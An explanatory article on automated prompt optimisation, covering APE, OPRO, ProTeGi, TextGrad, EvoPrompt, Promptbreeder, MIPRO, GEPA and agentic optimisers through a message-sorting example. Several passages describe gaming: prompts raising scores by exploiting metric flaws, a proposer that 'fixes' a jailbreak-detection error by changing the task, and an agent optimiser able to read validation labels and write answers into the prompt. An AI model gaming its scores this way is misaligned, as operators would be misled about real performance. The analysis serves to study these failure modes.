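# Automated prompt optimisation with language models as proposers: how it works and how far it can steer black-box models

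## Black-box models, prompts and the validation objective

Automated prompt optimisation changes how a language model behaves by searching over its instructions instead of retraining it. One language model writes candidate instructions for another, a program scores each candidate on examples with known answers, and the best scorer becomes the new prompt. The procedure needs only the model's text inputs and outputs, so a company can use it on a rented model whose weights it cannot access. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) presented it as a response to the "question of control" of how to get a very general model to do what people want, in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, one of the papers that started the field. How well it achieves this depends on which score the search maximises and how far that score can diverge from the behaviour the operator cares about.

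### What an operator can change

Most organisations that build on a large language model reach it through an API, which lets their program send text to the model and get text back. The operator, who runs the application, writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives ahead of every user message. The operator can also add worked examples, describe tools the model may call, and write ordinary code that fetches documents, checks answers or retries. The weights (the billions of numbers set by training) stay on the provider's servers, as do the activations (the intermediate values the model computes while it processes an input), which researchers with full access can read and alter. *Adaptive Prompt Structure Factorization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "API-only" access. A model that can be reached only this way is called a black box, and the operator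 gets neither its gradients (derivatives that show which small change would improve the output) nor its logits (the raw scores behind each choice of next word).

Providers have recently removed some of the other controls. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove randomness settings and requests for word probabilities whenever the model reasons before answering, which GPT-6 Astra always does. Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error if the operator writes the opening words of its answer or forces it to call a particular tool. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends written instructions for both purposes. Fine-tuning, where the provider trains a copy of the model further on the customer's examples, used to let customers change the weights indirectly. OpenAI closed its self-serve version to new users on 7 May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from anyone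 from 6 January 2027. Operators who download an open-weight model keep full access and can choose between training and prompting, but many others now have to rely mainly on prompting.

The earliest automatic methods need a model's weights, so they can't be used on a model available only through an API. AutoPrompt, which Shin and colleagues published in 2020, uses gradients to pick the words of a prompt. Prompt tuning and prefix-tuning, both from 2021, train strings of numbers to feed into the model instead of words. *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques* (Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) credits Honovich and colleagues with the first attempt to have a language model infer a readable instruction from a few solved examples. In 2022 Zhou and colleagues added a search with Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), which generates many such instructions, scores them and picks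 the best. They remarked at the time that gradient methods were becoming less practical as access moved to APIs.

### The validation objective

For example, a company might use a hosted model to sort customer messages into four queues: billing, delivery, technical and account. The hosted model is the *task model*, whose behaviour the company wants to steer. The search starts from a *seed prompt*, perhaps "Sort this message into one of four queues". A language model called the *proposer*, which can be the task model in another role, writes replacements. The proposer receives a *meta-prompt*, which contains its own instructions and whatever evidence the search supplies. Each prompt it writes is a *candidate* until the search accepts or rejects it. The *metric* turns one output into a number. In this example it can be exact match, which gives 1 if the queue agrees with the label and 0 if it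 doesn't. Other tasks need a program's check or a grade from another model.

The company labels 50 messages by hand as a validation set, which it uses to choose among prompts. It labels another 20 as a training set, and the proposer may see these along with the task model's mistakes on them. A further 100 form a test set, which the company uses once, to score the winning prompt after the search is over. The sets are kept separate because a proposer can write the answers to cases it has seen into the prompt, and because a score used to choose the winning prompt is no longer a fair measure of it. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same arrangement with 100 to 300 examples, half for finding failures and half for choosing among revisions, plus a separate test set.

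Papers use different names for the data on which prompts are chosen. Zhou and colleagues call it training data, and Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?*, also define the objective over a training set. Chen (2026) points out in *Simplicity Goes Far* that StablePrompt, which trains its proposer by reinforcement learning, reverses the roles of the two sets by taking the proposer's examples from the validation set and scoring candidates on training batches. StablePrompt then reports the best test score among its five leading prompts, so the final choice depends on the test set. Chen kept that protocol for comparison and calls the resulting figures optimistic.

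Write $x_i$ for a message, $y_i$ for its label, $M(p, x_i)$ for the task model's output under prompt $p$, and $s$ for the metric. The search tries to find the $p$ that maximises the *validation objective*:

$$V(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s\big(M(p, x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

With $n = 50$ and exact match, $V$ changes in steps of 0.02. Liu and colleagues use a validation set of this size and accept an edit if it gets one more example right, so a single example can decide whether a prompt is kept. A *rollout* is one run of the task system on one example, so scoring one candidate on the whole set takes 50 rollouts. Chen also counts the call to the proposer, which would make it 51. If an application chains several model calls, $p$ stands for all of their prompts together.

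No search can find the maximum in practice. A vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces allows $10^{100}$ possible prompts of twenty pieces, and Ramnath and colleagues describe the exact problem as intractable for that reason. The search compares only the prompts that the proposer happened to write.

### From the score to what the operator wants

The company wants the messages that arrive after launch to be sorted well. These messages have distribution $Q$, and the true quality of a prompt $p$ on them, $R_Q(p)$, is the average mark, from 0 to 1, that the operator would give the outputs after thinking carefully about each. The operator would have to read everything to compute this, so the company uses a metric instead.

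Two intermediate quantities help to separate the reasons why $V$ and $R_Q$ differ. $S_D(p)$ is the expected value of the metric on the source distribution $D$, the stream of messages from which the labelled examples came. It is what $V$ would settle down to with unlimited labelled examples. $S_Q(p)$ is the expected value of the same metric on deployment messages. For any prompt,

$$R_Q = V - (V - S_D) - (S_D - S_Q) - (S_Q - R_Q)$$

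This holds for any values because the terms cancel. It is useful because each bracket has its own cause. The first is chance inflation, which arises because 50 messages are a small sample and a search that keeps the highest of many noisy scores tends to keep a lucky one. The second is the change of inputs between labelling and use. The third is metric error, which includes reward hacking, where a prompt raises the score by exploiting a flaw in the metric. Any bracket can also be negative, for instance if live messages are easier than the labelled ones.

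A test set from the same stream estimates $S_D$. The *validation-test gap*, the winner's validation score minus its test score, therefore estimates only the first bracket. A prompt can pass its test with almost no gap and still do badly in use, because the test messages come from the same source as the validation messages and are scored with the same metric. Published statements of the goal mostly go no further than $S_D$ either. Zhou et al. and Chen both define the best prompt by an expected score over the task's population, which is closest to $S_D$, and then select on a finite sample.

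Suppose the winning prompt sorts 46 of the 50 validation messages correctly, so $V = 0.92$. On the whole source stream, its accuracy would be 0.85. After launch, customers write about a new product that none of the labelled messages mention, and accuracy falls to 0.76. That figure still counts some messages as correct that the operator would have wanted handled differently. For example, a fraud report goes to "billing", which matches its label, but the operator would have wanted a person to see it at once. Counting such cases as errors gives the prompt's true quality, 0.72.

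$$0.72 = 0.92 - 0.07 - 0.09 - 0.04$$

The same sum applies to the seed prompt, which scored 0.78 on validation. Nobody picked it for its score, so luck is as likely to have lowered that score as raised it, and zero is a fair guess for the first bracket. If the seed prompt loses 0.05 to the new messages and 0.02 to the metric, its true quality is 0.71, and the 14-point gain on validation shrinks to one point in use.

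The comparison with the seed also shows when these errors do harm. If every prompt's score were 0.20 too high, the company would have a bad forecast but would still pick the right prompt. Trouble comes from differences between prompts. Let $g(p) = V(p) - R_Q(p)$, the sum of the three brackets. If the search prefers $\hat p$ to another candidate $c$, then $V(\hat p) \ge V(c)$, and it follows that

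$$R_Q(c) - R_Q(\hat p) \le g(\hat p) - g(c)$$

So the search picks a worse candidate over a better one only when the worse one's score is more inflated, and the loss in true performance is at most the difference in inflation.

The identity describes one prompt at a time, so it leaves out a further loss: the proposer may never have written the best prompt. Suppose the best possible prompt for this task has a true quality of 0.83, and the best candidate has 0.75. The company loses 0.08 in quality, and a more accurate score would not recover it. (Picking the 0.72 prompt over the 0.75 one loses another 0.03, which does come from the brackets.) The operator usually can't measure the 0.08 loss, because that would require the missing prompt.

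### What the framing assumes

Maximising $V$ makes sense under conditions that the formula leaves unstated, one of which is that correct labels exist. Labels are easy to get for sorting messages. *Embedding by Elicitation* (Lin, Letham and colleagues, 2026) describes operators who have no labels and instead get one delayed aggregate figure for each prompt they deploy, such as a rate of completed tasks, safety incidents or satisfied users. They cannot trace this figure back to individual answers. Lin and colleagues built a search that works from such figures, though they tested it with benchmark accuracy in place of the deployment figure. Wrong labels are harder to notice than missing ones. If the company's labeller put two refund disputes under "technical", a prompt that repeats both mistakes scores 0.04 higher than one that classifies both correctly, and the identity counts the damage as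 metric error.

The examples also have to resemble the inputs the system receives in use, or the second bracketed term grows. It can grow long after launch, as customers and products change. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a catalogue of measurement failures in AI systems, lists drift in production inputs separately from changes to the model, and warns that error-rate alarms detect neither.

The metric also has to rank outputs as the operator would. Exact match penalises every wrong queue equally, but a delivery question sent to billing takes someone a minute to forward, while a fraud report sent to delivery may cost the customer a lot of money.

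Even if a metric scores each output correctly, its average may be the wrong summary. The winning prompt missed four of the 50 messages. Those could be four odd ones or every fraud report in the set, and $V$ is 0.92 in both cases. *SPEAR* (2026) describes an optimiser that can examine errors case by case and can maximise the average of one metric subject to a floor on the average of a second, the "guard" metric. The company could, for example, require the prompt to catch at least 95% of fraud reports. This is only a partial remedy, because the floor protects only what somebody thought to measure, and it would give little protection with three or four fraud reports in the validation set.

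The last assumption is that the task model stays the same, and there is fairly direct evidence against it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) notes that API users have no guarantee of a stable model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes swapping one model for another from drift within a single nominal model, where the endpoint keeps its name but the configuration behind it may change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months, looking for shifts in the probabilities of a single output token. It found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints. Two of the providers contacted about them declined to give details, and one of those added that it makes changes regularly. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were in open-weight models, where users might expect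 the most stability. This doesn't show that closed models are more stable, because the method can't monitor endpoints that don't return probabilities.

Providers also announce model changes more often than a company might like. OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, after six months' notice, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for 30 September 2026 gave users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 two months to move. The identity doesn't account for these changes, because it assumes $M$ is the same model throughout. After a switch, the company has a validation score for a model that no longer answers its customers. The assumption can also fail within a single afternoon. When the safety filters on Claude Fable 5.1 block a request, Anthropic lets operators pass it automatically to Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5, so one prompt may be steering two or three models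 when the search tested it on only one.

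## How a language model proposes new prompts

A search can only find a good prompt if the proposer writes one. Most methods use the proposer in the same loop and differ mainly in the evidence they give it: a few solved examples, a list of earlier prompts with their scores, or the task model's mistakes. The experiments from 2022 to 2024 used models much weaker than current ones, so their scores are out of date, but newer methods still use their proposal steps.

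### The common loop

Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, wrote down a general loop that covers APE and several later methods. With the proposal step spelled out, it looks like this:

```
kept = [seed prompt]
score the seed prompt
repeat until the budget runs out:
    evidence    = material from the training set and earlier rounds
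    meta-prompt = request to the proposer + evidence
    candidates  = k samples from proposer(meta-prompt)
    for each candidate:
        run the task model under it on a batch of labelled examples
        score = average metric over the batch
    kept = the prompts worth keeping, given all scores so far
return the best-scoring prompt in kept
```

If k is 8 and the batch is the support company's whole validation set of 50 messages, one round takes eight calls to the proposer and 400 rollouts. A proposer that runs behind an API usually stores nothing between calls. It can use information from an earlier round only if the program includes it in the meta-prompt, so the kind of search depends largely on the line that sets `evidence`.

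### Inferring an instruction from solved examples

In APE, the meta-prompt contains a few inputs with their correct outputs (five pairs in Zhou and colleagues' main experiments), and the proposer has to infer what instruction would have produced them. For the support messages, the pairs might include "I was charged twice" with the answer "billing" and "The app crashes when I open it" with "technical". The proposer might reply "Assign each message to the responsible department". The simplest template leaves the instruction for the end, because ordinary models write from left to right. Another template uses a model that can fill gaps, so the blank can go at the top of the text, where instructions usually are.

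The program samples 50 such guesses by default, scores them and keeps the best. This is the common loop run once, so the scores are never fed back to the proposer. When Zhou and colleagues raised the number of guesses from 4 to 128, test accuracy kept rising, but by smaller and smaller amounts, and it matched human-written prompts at 64. A stronger proposer also helps. Every instruction from the largest InstructGPT model worked reasonably well on an easy task, turning nouns into plurals, but half of its instructions for a harder task were off-topic.

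APE has an optional second stage, in which the proposer receives a high-scoring prompt and the request to "Generate a variation of the following instruction while keeping the semantic meaning". This stage raised the average quality of the pool, but the best prompt tended to stay the same and the gains faded after about three rounds. Zhou and colleagues therefore left it off by default. The gains were probably limited because a request for a paraphrase gives the proposer no new information about the task.

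APE's main result, from 2022, covers 24 short language tasks with InstructGPT as the task model. APE's prompts had an interquartile mean accuracy (the average of the middle half of the results) of 0.810, against 0.749 for prompts written by people. The best-known APE prompt came from a variant for reasoning problems. Zhou and colleagues collected InstructGPT's worked solutions, discarded those with wrong answers, and searched for an opening that made the correct solutions as probable as possible. The resulting prompt starts "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and adds that the aim is to be sure of the right answer. It raised accuracy over the hand-written "Let's think step by step" from 40.7% to 43.0% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, and from 78.7% to 82.0% on the easier MultiArith. This variant needs the task model's word probabilities, so it can't run on a model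 that returns only text.

### Showing the proposer its earlier scores

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), a method that puts the history of the search into the meta-prompt. The meta-prompt lists the 20 best instructions so far, from worst to best, each with its accuracy rounded to a whole number. It then gives three solved examples, with a marker where the new instruction will go. It ends by asking for an instruction that differs from the old ones and "has a score as high as possible". The program sends the meta-prompt eight times, with enough randomness to get different answers, and adds the eight new instructions and their scores to the history.

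OPRO relies on language models' ability to continue a pattern, and its meta-prompt doesn't explain how to improve a prompt. Yang and colleagues first tested this ability on numbers. They gave models pairs of coefficients for a straight line, with each pair's error, and asked for a better pair. When the history showed the error falling from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), GPT-4's most likely next proposal was (8, 4). The ability has limits. When asked to find the shortest tour through a set of cities, every model they tried solved all five 10-city instances, but none solved a 50-city one.

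On GSM8K, the task model was PaLM 2-L, a 2023 Google model without instruction training, and the proposer was its instruction-trained version. The seed prompt, "Let's solve the problem", scored 60.5% on the examples that guided the search. The proposer then produced "Let's break it down!" at step 4, which scored 71.3%, and "Let's do the math!" at step 6, which scored 78.2%. At step 107 it produced "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2% on the test set, compared with 71.8% for "Let's think step by step" and 34.0% for no instruction. Most of the gain over no instruction probably comes from getting the model to write out its working. Models such as GPT-6 Astra now do this unprompted, so this sort of wording can improve their scores much less.

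Yang and colleagues also tested which parts of the meta-prompt mattered. Performance fell when they removed the scores or the solved examples, and ten examples were no better than three. Listing the prompts from worst to best worked better than the reverse or a random order, possibly because models tend to imitate whatever is nearest the end of their input. They also compared the full loop with generating 50 candidates at once, without any history. On GSM8K, the best of those 50 was still the seed prompt, while the loop had found "Let's do the math!" after writing about as many. APE had found that extra rounds add little, but its later rounds only paraphrased good prompts, whereas OPRO's proposer can compare many prompts and their scores.

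That comparison seems to need a capable proposer. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) repeated the method with Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and with Gemini Pro. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) reports that results in such tests depended strongly on the model, and that smaller models had trouble using long histories. Current proposers are far stronger than any of these, so the finding matters mainly to operators who want to use a small, cheap model.

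For the support company, one OPRO step might work as follows. The meta-prompt lists three prompts:

- "Sort this message into one of four queues", score 78
- "Decide which team should handle this message", score 82
- "Decide which team can solve the customer's problem", score 84

Three labelled messages come next, followed by the request. The scores rise as the wording focuses more on the customer's needs. A capable proposer will use this pattern and may write "Work out what the customer needs, then choose the team that can provide it". The company tests this prompt on its 50 validation messages, and it scores 86.

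The proposer's input doesn't show which messages the 84-point prompt got wrong. The score would be the same whether all eight errors were refund requests sent to the delivery queue or eight unrelated oddities. A score on 50 messages can take only 51 values, so it carries at most $\log_2 51 \approx 5.7$ bits of information, and a full history of 20 scores carries at most about 113 bits.

### Turning errors into written criticism

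Yang and colleagues filled OPRO's example slots with cases that earlier prompts had got wrong, so that the proposer could see the mistakes, but the results were about the same. They concluded that the error cases alone didn't give the proposer enough information to identify the cause of the errors.

Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, put the diagnosis in a separate model call. Their method, ProTeGi, runs the current prompt on 64 training examples and collects the errors in groups of four. In the first call, the proposer receives the current prompt and a group of errors, with a request for four reasons why the prompt "could have gotten these examples wrong". For each reason, the proposer then writes an improved prompt in a second call, which contains the prompt, the errors and that reason. A third call paraphrases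 each new prompt twice, using APE's request for variations, so one group of errors yields four edited prompts and eight paraphrases. To limit the number of rollouts, the program scores only eight randomly chosen successors of each parent and selects a "beam" of four prompts for the next round with a bandit method, which gives more rollouts to promising candidates.

Pryzant and colleagues call the written criticism a textual gradient, by analogy with ordinary training, where the algorithm steps against the gradient to reduce the error. The criticism describes what is wrong with the prompt, and the edit is meant to correct it. The method computes no derivative, and the edit may not reduce the error.

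A new prompt doesn't always address the criticism that led to it. In one example from Pryzant and colleagues, the seed prompt for hate speech detection was "Is the following text hate speech?", and the task model wrongly flagged a sarcastic comment about a prison sentence in New Zealand. The criticism was that the prompt assumes hate speech is always explicit and direct. The new prompt asks "Does the following text contain language that targets a group of people" on the basis of religion, gender or other characteristics. That may well be a better definition, but it has little to do with the criticism, and Pryzant and colleagues suggest that the model drew on its prior knowledge of the concept.

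The other example concerns detecting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get an AI system to break its own rules. The task model missed a message that asked for common child-grooming techniques, supposedly for a school project. The criticism was that the prompt was "too narrowly focused on detecting jailbreak attacks", and the proposer then wrote a prompt for detecting messages about child grooming, which fixed the one error by changing the task. The scoring step has to reject candidates like this, which it can do only if the labelled examples cover enough of the original task.

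The 2023 experiments covered jailbreaks, hate speech, political lies and Arabic sarcasm, mostly with GPT-3.5 as both proposer and task model. On average, ProTeGi beat the seed prompts by 15.3% and APE-style paraphrasing by 3.9%, measured by F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms. Both figures use the highest test score among the prompts in the final beam, so they are somewhat optimistic. In a separate run of 12 trials per task, with very few rollouts per candidate, ProTeGi was five points more accurate than paraphrasing on jailbreaks but only one or two points more accurate on the other three tasks. Criticism may help most when the seed prompt describes an unfamiliar task badly, but four tasks are too few to tell.

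Now suppose the support company takes a reflective step from the same 84-point prompt that OPRO used. The program runs it on the 20 training messages and finds three errors:

| Message | Label | Task model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| "My parcel never came and I want my money back" | billing | delivery |
| "The app froze and charged me twice, please refund one" | billing | technical |
| "I can't log in to change my delivery address" | account | delivery |

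When asked to diagnose the errors, the proposer might write that the prompt doesn't say what to do when a message mentions two problems. It could then propose: "Choose the queue for what the customer must have done first. Refund requests go to billing even if a late parcel or a fault in the app caused them." The proposer needed the messages, the labels and the wrong answers to come up with the rule about refunds, which it could not have worked out from scores alone.

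The extra detail is risky because the proposer is generalising from only three messages. The refund labels may reflect company policy or one labeller's habit, and the proposer has no way to distinguish the two. If it infers the wrong rule, the prompt will contain a rule that causes errors in other cases. An OPRO prompt is usually a general phrase, so it is less likely to fail in this way.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, extended the idea to systems that chain several model calls or tools. TextGrad first asks a model to criticise the final output. It then passes the criticism back one step at a time, much as training software passes gradients back through the layers of a neural network. For a single prompt $p$ and output $\hat y$, the second step is

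$$\text{criticism}(p) = \text{LLM}\big(p,\ \hat y,\ \text{criticism}(\hat y)\big)$$

The meta-prompt for this step contains the exchange with the task model, the criticism of its output, and a request for ways to improve the prompt. Another call uses the suggestions to rewrite the prompt. If a piece of text feeds into several later steps, TextGrad collects the criticism from each of them. A system with $n$ connections needs at most $n$ extra model calls per round to produce the criticism. The same method can also revise a single answer, a piece of code or a description of a molecule.

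Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the method on prompts by having GPT-4o criticise and revise prompts for the weaker GPT-3.5. They ran 12 rounds with three training examples each and accepted a new prompt only if it raised the validation score. On a task of counting objects in a list, GPT-3.5 scored 77.8% with the starting prompt, which included an instruction to think step by step. It scored 91.9% with the final prompt, whose advice begins "List each item and its quantity in a clear and consistent format". Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 81.1% on GSM8K and from 76.7% to 79.8% on sorting words. A competing method that added eight worked examples to the prompt and left the instruction unchanged scored the same on GSM8K and word sorting, and 84.9% on counting. These experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from the criticism and how much from having a stronger model write the prompt.

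### Mutation and crossover

Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of solutions, combine and alter the better ones, and discard the rest. They normally work on strings of numbers or symbols, which are easy to change at random. A random change to an English sentence usually produces nonsense, so *EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to make the changes.

In the genetic version of EvoPrompt, the program picks two parent prompts from a population of ten, with probability proportional to their scores. Following a meta-prompt, the proposer crosses the two prompts over and then mutates the result. Crossover might combine "Decide which team should handle this message" and "Name the customer's main problem" into "Decide which team should handle the customer's main problem". Mutation might then change "decide" to "identify" or add a phrase.

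The other version imitates differential evolution, an algorithm that builds new vectors of numbers as $y = a + F(b - c)$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are members of the population and $F$ scales the difference between $b$ and $c$. For prompts, the proposer finds the parts in which two prompts differ, mutates only those parts, combines them with the best prompt so far, and crosses the result with an existing prompt. It doesn't mutate the wording the two prompts share because that wording has survived earlier rounds. When Guo and colleagues let the proposer mutate shared wording too, accuracy at telling subjective from objective sentences fell from 75.6% to 69.9%.

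On seven classification tasks in 2023, with GPT-3.5 proposing prompts for the small open model Alpaca-7B, differential evolution averaged 77.1% and the genetic version 76.3%, compared with 73.8% for APE and 71.1% for a set of hand-written instructions. Some of the winning prompts are strange. One prompt for sorting questions into six types tells the model to answer in a way that is "understandable for non-native English speakers" and confuses which categories are inputs and which are outputs. It scored 68.0%, compared with 50.6% for a clear hand-written instruction.

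EvoPrompt gives its proposer only the wording of the parent prompts, without task examples or scores, so the starting population has to contain useful ideas. Yang and colleagues tested this by starting OPRO and both versions of EvoPrompt from two generic prompts on GSM8K. OPRO improved steadily, while both versions of EvoPrompt got worse. EvoPrompt's differential evolution version did find improvements on a set of questions about sport, where the starting prompts named the task. The comparison comes from OPRO's developers, but the explanation that EvoPrompt depends on its starting prompts is plausible. Guo and colleagues recommend starting from existing human-written prompts, which supply the knowledge the proposer lacks.

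Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, let the requests to the proposer evolve as well. Each member of their population carries one or more task prompts $P$ and a mutation prompt $M$, which tells the proposer how to alter them. The program produces new versions of both:

$$P' = \text{LLM}(M + P), \qquad M' = \text{LLM}(H + M)$$

The plus sign means joining two texts, and $H$ is a fixed request to summarise and improve the mutation prompt. One of the starting mutation prompts asks the model to reword the instruction and adds "there's a good chap". Seven other operators vary the prompts further. In one, the model lists 100 hints about the problem and the program takes the first. In another, the model works backwards from a correct solution to an instruction, as in APE. In each contest, the program compares two members on 100 random training questions, then overwrites the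 loser with a mutated copy of the winner.

Promptbreeder (Fernando and colleagues) and OPRO (Yang and colleagues) disagree about whether a proposer can use scores. In preliminary experiments, Promptbreeder found that the model didn't understand the scores and copied entries from the list of prompts. OPRO got better proposals when it included the scores, and its evidence is stronger because it comes from an ablation with three repetitions. Promptbreeder also observed the model imitating the last prompts in the list, which OPRO had only suggested as an explanation for why order mattered. To counter this, Promptbreeder sorted the prompts from worst to best but told the model they were sorted from best to worst, which seemed to make its proposals more diverse.

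With PaLM 2-L as the task model, Promptbreeder reached 83.9% on GSM8K, compared with 80.2% for OPRO, and its winning prompt was "SOLUTION". On hate speech detection, it evolved two long prompts, applied in sequence, that scored 89%, compared with 80% for the plain instruction "Determine whether a text contains hate speech". The one-word winner suggests that the search found quirks of the model at least as often as it found good explanations of the task.

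### Programs with several prompts

Many applications use more than one prompt. The support company might use one model call to summarise each message and a second to choose the queue from the summary. If the final answer is wrong, the metric doesn't show which prompt caused the error, a problem known as credit assignment. Scoring each call separately would require labels for the summaries, which the company doesn't have.

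Opsahl-Ong and colleagues built MIPRO for such programs. It writes all of its candidates before the main search begins. It runs the program on training inputs and records the input and output of every call. Whenever the final answer scores well enough, it treats the intermediate steps as good too and saves them as demonstrations, meaning worked examples to put in the prompt. If the company's program sorts a message correctly, the message and its summary become a demonstration for the first call, and the summary and its queue become one for the second. This method can save bad demonstrations, for example when a poor summary still leads to the right queue.

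The proposer then writes several instructions for each call. Its meta-prompt can include a description of patterns in the data, a summary of what the program does, some of the saved demonstrations, and earlier prompts with their scores. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues expected the best mix to depend on the task. For example, a summary of the data might be essential for a logic puzzle but only distract a small proposer on familiar factual questions. One variant therefore tunes the meta-prompt's contents from trial to trial.

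After that, MIPRO only chooses combinations of instructions and demonstrations. A Bayesian model predicts from past scores which ones work well together, and the program tries the promising combinations. This separates credit assignment from writing, so the proposer doesn't have to work out which call caused a low score. But the search can't use these scores to write new candidates. For example, if none of the instructions for the second call mentions refunds, the search can't add one that does.

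In the 2024 experiments, MIPRO beat the baseline optimisers on five of seven programs with Llama 3 8B, by up to 13% in accuracy. Choosing demonstrations was often essential for the largest gains, while instructions mattered more on tasks with conditional rules. A rule such as "refunds go to billing unless the payment is disputed" is easier to write down than to convey in a few examples.

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto; Agrawal et al., 2025) goes back to writing new prompts throughout the search. It runs the program on a few examples and gives the proposer the full execution traces, which include the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. The proposer describes what went wrong and rewrites the prompt for one module (one of the program's model calls), leaving the others unchanged. GEPA then tests the change. It can also combine lessons from different branches of the search by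 drawing on a Pareto frontier, a set of attempts that each have strengths the others lack.

The trace includes the output of each intermediate call, which neither an OPRO score nor a ProTeGi error contains. For example, a customer might ask for money back for a missing parcel and be sent to the wrong queue. If the proposer saw only the message, its label and the wrong queue, it would probably add a rule about refunds to the prompt that chooses the queue. But the trace might show that the first call summarised the message as "Parcel has not arrived" and left out the request for money. The second call, which chooses the queue, would then lack the information it needed, so the proposer should rewrite the summary prompt instead.

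GEPA beat MIPROv2, the successor to MIPRO, by more than 10% overall and by 12% in accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems. GEPA differs from MIPROv2 in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from reading traces and how much from how it selects prompts.

### Agents that run the search

In all of these methods, a person wrote the loop and the proposer carries out only one step of it. Several optimisers from 2026 let the model control the loop too. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes a coding agent (a language model that acts repeatedly through tools) that decides what to do after each result. It can read and write files, run Python, test a prompt, or review old results. It also summarises its history when it grows too long, and keeps a file of lessons that it periodically rereads and updates. The loop contains nothing specific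 to prompts, so the same agent can improve a program or a training script if given different tools and instructions.

A proposer that can run code can check how common an error is. ProTeGi's proposer sees four errors at a time and cannot check whether they are typical. An agent working for the support company could write a script to count how often the task model confuses each pair of queues, then read the misrouted messages from the pair it confuses most often. It could also test a hypothesis about refunds on every refund message before changing the prompt. *SPEAR*, the optimiser with the guard metric, also uses an agent that can run code.

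*AgentFactory* (2026) has the model work in a more fixed order. In each round, the optimiser model first writes a structured plan based on a description of the task, the available models, the possible workflow designs and the record of earlier attempts. Separate stages then carry out the plan. The planning stage needs only text, but one of the later stages fine-tunes models, including choosing the data and training settings, so the complete method needs more access than a black-box model offers.

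An early attempt to let a model direct its own search went badly. In 2023, Pryzant and colleagues gave AutoGPT, an open-source agent, the same examples and errors as ProTeGi and let it revise the prompt for six rounds. AutoGPT's prompts for detecting jailbreaks and sarcasm did worse than the seed prompts. Across all four tasks, ProTeGi beat AutoGPT by an average of 15.2% and the seed by 15.3%, so AutoGPT's average was almost the same as the seed's. Current models can work through software tasks that take a skilled person a day, so this result is a poor guide to what an agent would do now.

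An agent that can open files and analyse every result may also be able to read the 50 validation messages and their labels, a problem the older loops mostly avoided. It could then write the answers into the prompt, which separating the training and validation messages was meant to prevent. In the company's original arrangement, the proposer sees only the 20 training messages, and the validation messages stay inside the scoring program. The company can keep them out of the agent's reach by running the scoring on a separate machine that returns only the average, but then the agent can analyse errors only on the training messages.

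## How candidates are scored and selected

After the proposer writes candidate prompts, the search selects which to keep using only their scores on a limited number of examples. Scoring the same prompt again would often give a different number. Selection rules differ in how many rollouts they use for each candidate and in how they treat a prompt that does well on a few examples and badly on the rest.

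### Metrics and their noise

Exact match works for short answers, but it marks correct answers wrong when they are in the wrong form. The agent in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* sorted 126 answers marked wrong on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, and found that 57 were too wordy. In one, the model wrote "No, only Terence Fisher was a British film director" where the label was "no". Under this metric, adding an instruction to keep answers short can raise a prompt's score a lot. Program checks suit tasks with many acceptable outputs. For example, a program can run unit tests on code or check that a reply has the requested length. The method in *GEPA* also passes the checker's messages, such as compiler errors, to the proposer, but it selects candidates by score alone.

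If the interface gives word probabilities, the metric can be the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the task model assigns to the correct answer. This metric can detect progress that exact match misses, for example when a new prompt raises the probability of "billing" from 0.1 to 0.4 but another queue is still more likely. Pryzant and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that using log-likelihood didn't help ProTeGi. For outputs such as a drafted reply to a customer, the metric is often a score from an LLM judge, which has its own errors and biases.

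Any of these scores is only an estimate of $S_D(p)$, the prompt's expected score on the source stream. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*, define this expectation over both the inputs and the model's randomly sampled outputs, and both add noise. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Budgeted Prompt-Set Expansion and Refinement for Language Models via Simulation Optimization*, likewise treat each evaluation as a draw from a random system, since the same prompt and input can produce different answers. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the task model gets message $i$ right under a given prompt. If the search draws $n$ messages at random and runs each of them $r$ times, the variance of the average score is

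$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(q) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}{r}\right)$$

Under the support company's 84-point prompt, the model might get 76% of messages right every time, get 8% wrong every time and have an even chance on the other 16%. In that case, running 50 messages once each gives a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 5.2 points. Running each message five times lowers it only to 4.5 points, because repeats don't reduce the error that comes from which messages were sampled. Using the same 250 rollouts on 250 different messages would lower it to 2.3 points.

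Repeated runs are more useful when examples are scarce. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* uses only 45 competition problems for validation in mathematics and runs each five times. Output noise can matter in large sets too. HotpotQA has 500 validation examples, but when the agent re-ran validation on its best prompt for that task, the score fell by 4.2 points. It then decided to trust only consistent improvements of three to five points.

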